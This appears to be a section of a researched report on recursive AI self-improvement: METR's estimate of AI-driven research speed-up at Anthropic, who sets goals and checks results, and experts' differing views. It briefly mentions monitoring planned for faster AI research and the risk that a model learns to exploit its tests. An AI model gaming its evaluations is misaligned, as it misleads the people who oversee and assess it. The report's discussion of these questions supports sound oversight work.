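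In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that agents are much weaker at real work than at benchmarks. Between June and October, the length of task that agents could finish 80% of the time, measured in human working time, rose far more slowly on OpenAI's real research tasks than forecasts based on benchmarks had predicted. Naam used little data from Anthropic, which had not released equally detailed figures.

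### Has the pace of research doubled?

Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, and it plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by then. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and judged that figure more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above 2.

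Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, 11 weeks to examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Rodriguez summarises its conclusions in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is short for recursive self-improvement). METR's best guess was that, on tasks that are easy to measure, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

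METR concluded that extra computing power did not cause the acceleration. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it but could not explain why it had lasted.

These findings conflict less with Anthropic's August statement than the headlines suggest. If research runs at twice its former pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would make it about 1.8 times as fast, just under the threshold. The same calculation gives 2.6 times at the top of METR's range and 1.24 times at the bottom. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

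Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the details could help other companies go faster, and accepted that leaving them out makes METR's work harder to check. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, including that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

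### Who sets goals, chooses experiments and accepts results

METR measured how fast the research moves, not how much of it the models control. Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis at Stanford University on self-improving AI, discussed this with Der Spiegel in June and said he would start work at OpenAI within days. The resulting article, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), reports two reasons why Yang thinks self-improvement still depends on people.

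People still decide which part of the code a model should improve. Yang says that a truly self-learning system would need only one instruction, to develop a superintelligence, and would then break that goal into smaller tasks itself. Models are also not good enough at judging their own results. According to Schlak, Anthropic's developers have to check Claude's code line by line because it too often contains something that doesn't work. Yang calls verification "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems".

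Amdahl's law applies to teams as well as software. If checking takes a fifth of a team's time and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the team can work at most five times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review is now the bottleneck at Anthropic.

Since Yang spoke, the evidence on choosing experiments has moved further than the evidence on setting goals:

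| | doubleAI's agent | AlphaEvolve | A-Evolve-Training | Claude at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changed? | Architecture and training of another network, or of the model itself | Training code | Training recipe, and through it a model's weights | Code and experiments for later models |
| Who set the goal? | People | People | People | People |
| Who chose the experiments? | The agent | Gemini models, guided by automatic scores | The agents, within fixed rules | Claude for some of the work, staff for the rest |
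| Who accepted the results? | The agent, within rules that people set | Automatic scoring, then Google for use in its products | The agents, guided by the leaderboard | Staff, with human code review |
| Did it last? | Yes, as part of the network | Yes, in Google's systems | Yes, as a trained model and a written policy | Yes, in later models |

Agents can accept results by themselves when a program can score them, as with running time or puzzle answers. The reversal in A-Evolve-Training is a partial answer to Yang, because the agents noticed that one of their scores had become misleading, but they could do so only because they had another score to compare it with. Research on a new model often has no such reference, since a useful change may lower some scores and raise others. Turing Post, an AI newsletter, also considers choosing worthwhile problems and reliably checking results the difficult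 parts.

### Whether any of this is new

Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports on a September 2026 preprint by researchers in China that ranks AI systems from Level 1 to Level 5. People lead development at the lower levels. At higher levels, systems increasingly identify their own weaknesses and decide how to address them, and eventually make "meta-improvements", or improvements to the way they improve themselves. The meta agent that rewrote its own search policy and the hyperagents that edited their own editing code both did a little of this, but they worked towards goals that people had set.

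Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of AI generating better and better AIs by itself is "nonsense". He pointed out that systems in evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning have refined themselves in response to feedback for decades. A system that really improved itself recursively would also have to improve its own training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world.

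Bentley is right about the history, since SEAL and the Darwin Gödel Machine both use these older methods. A rising score after several rounds of feedback does not show that a system has become better at improving itself. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, takes a milder view. He told ABC News that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next, with minor improvements and no big creative leaps.

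His conditions are now a weaker reason to dismiss the newer work, because models contribute to some of them. AlphaEvolve sped up Gemini's training and proposed a simpler arithmetic circuit, which Google verified and built into the design of a forthcoming AI chip. These contributions are small, and people still design and manufacture the chips. There has been least progress on his condition of testing in real-world settings, since every system here relied on benchmarks, automatic scores or human review.

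Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, argues that the amount of work models do is what matters. He told ABC News that research gets faster as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people. METR's estimate supports him on measurable tasks. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) supports Bentley on the larger claim. It concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing them, but that no study has shown that self-improvement reliably accelerates.

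Researchers' forecasts differ. Schmidhuber told Der Spiegel that he expects models to overcome the remaining barriers, and that the real leap will come when robots can build more robots. Jeff Clune, one of the researchers behind the Darwin Gödel Machine, estimated the chance of a self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five. He also co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which has raised more than $650 million to build a self-improving AI.

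The five-level proposal adds that even a working loop has no point if developing and testing each new model costs more than the improvement is worth. It also calls for a reliable way to tell a more capable model from one that has learned to exploit its tests. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, doubts that anyone will be able to name the last model that people built. She told Live Science that the scale describes a gradual handover of responsibility, so there may be no single moment when it happens.
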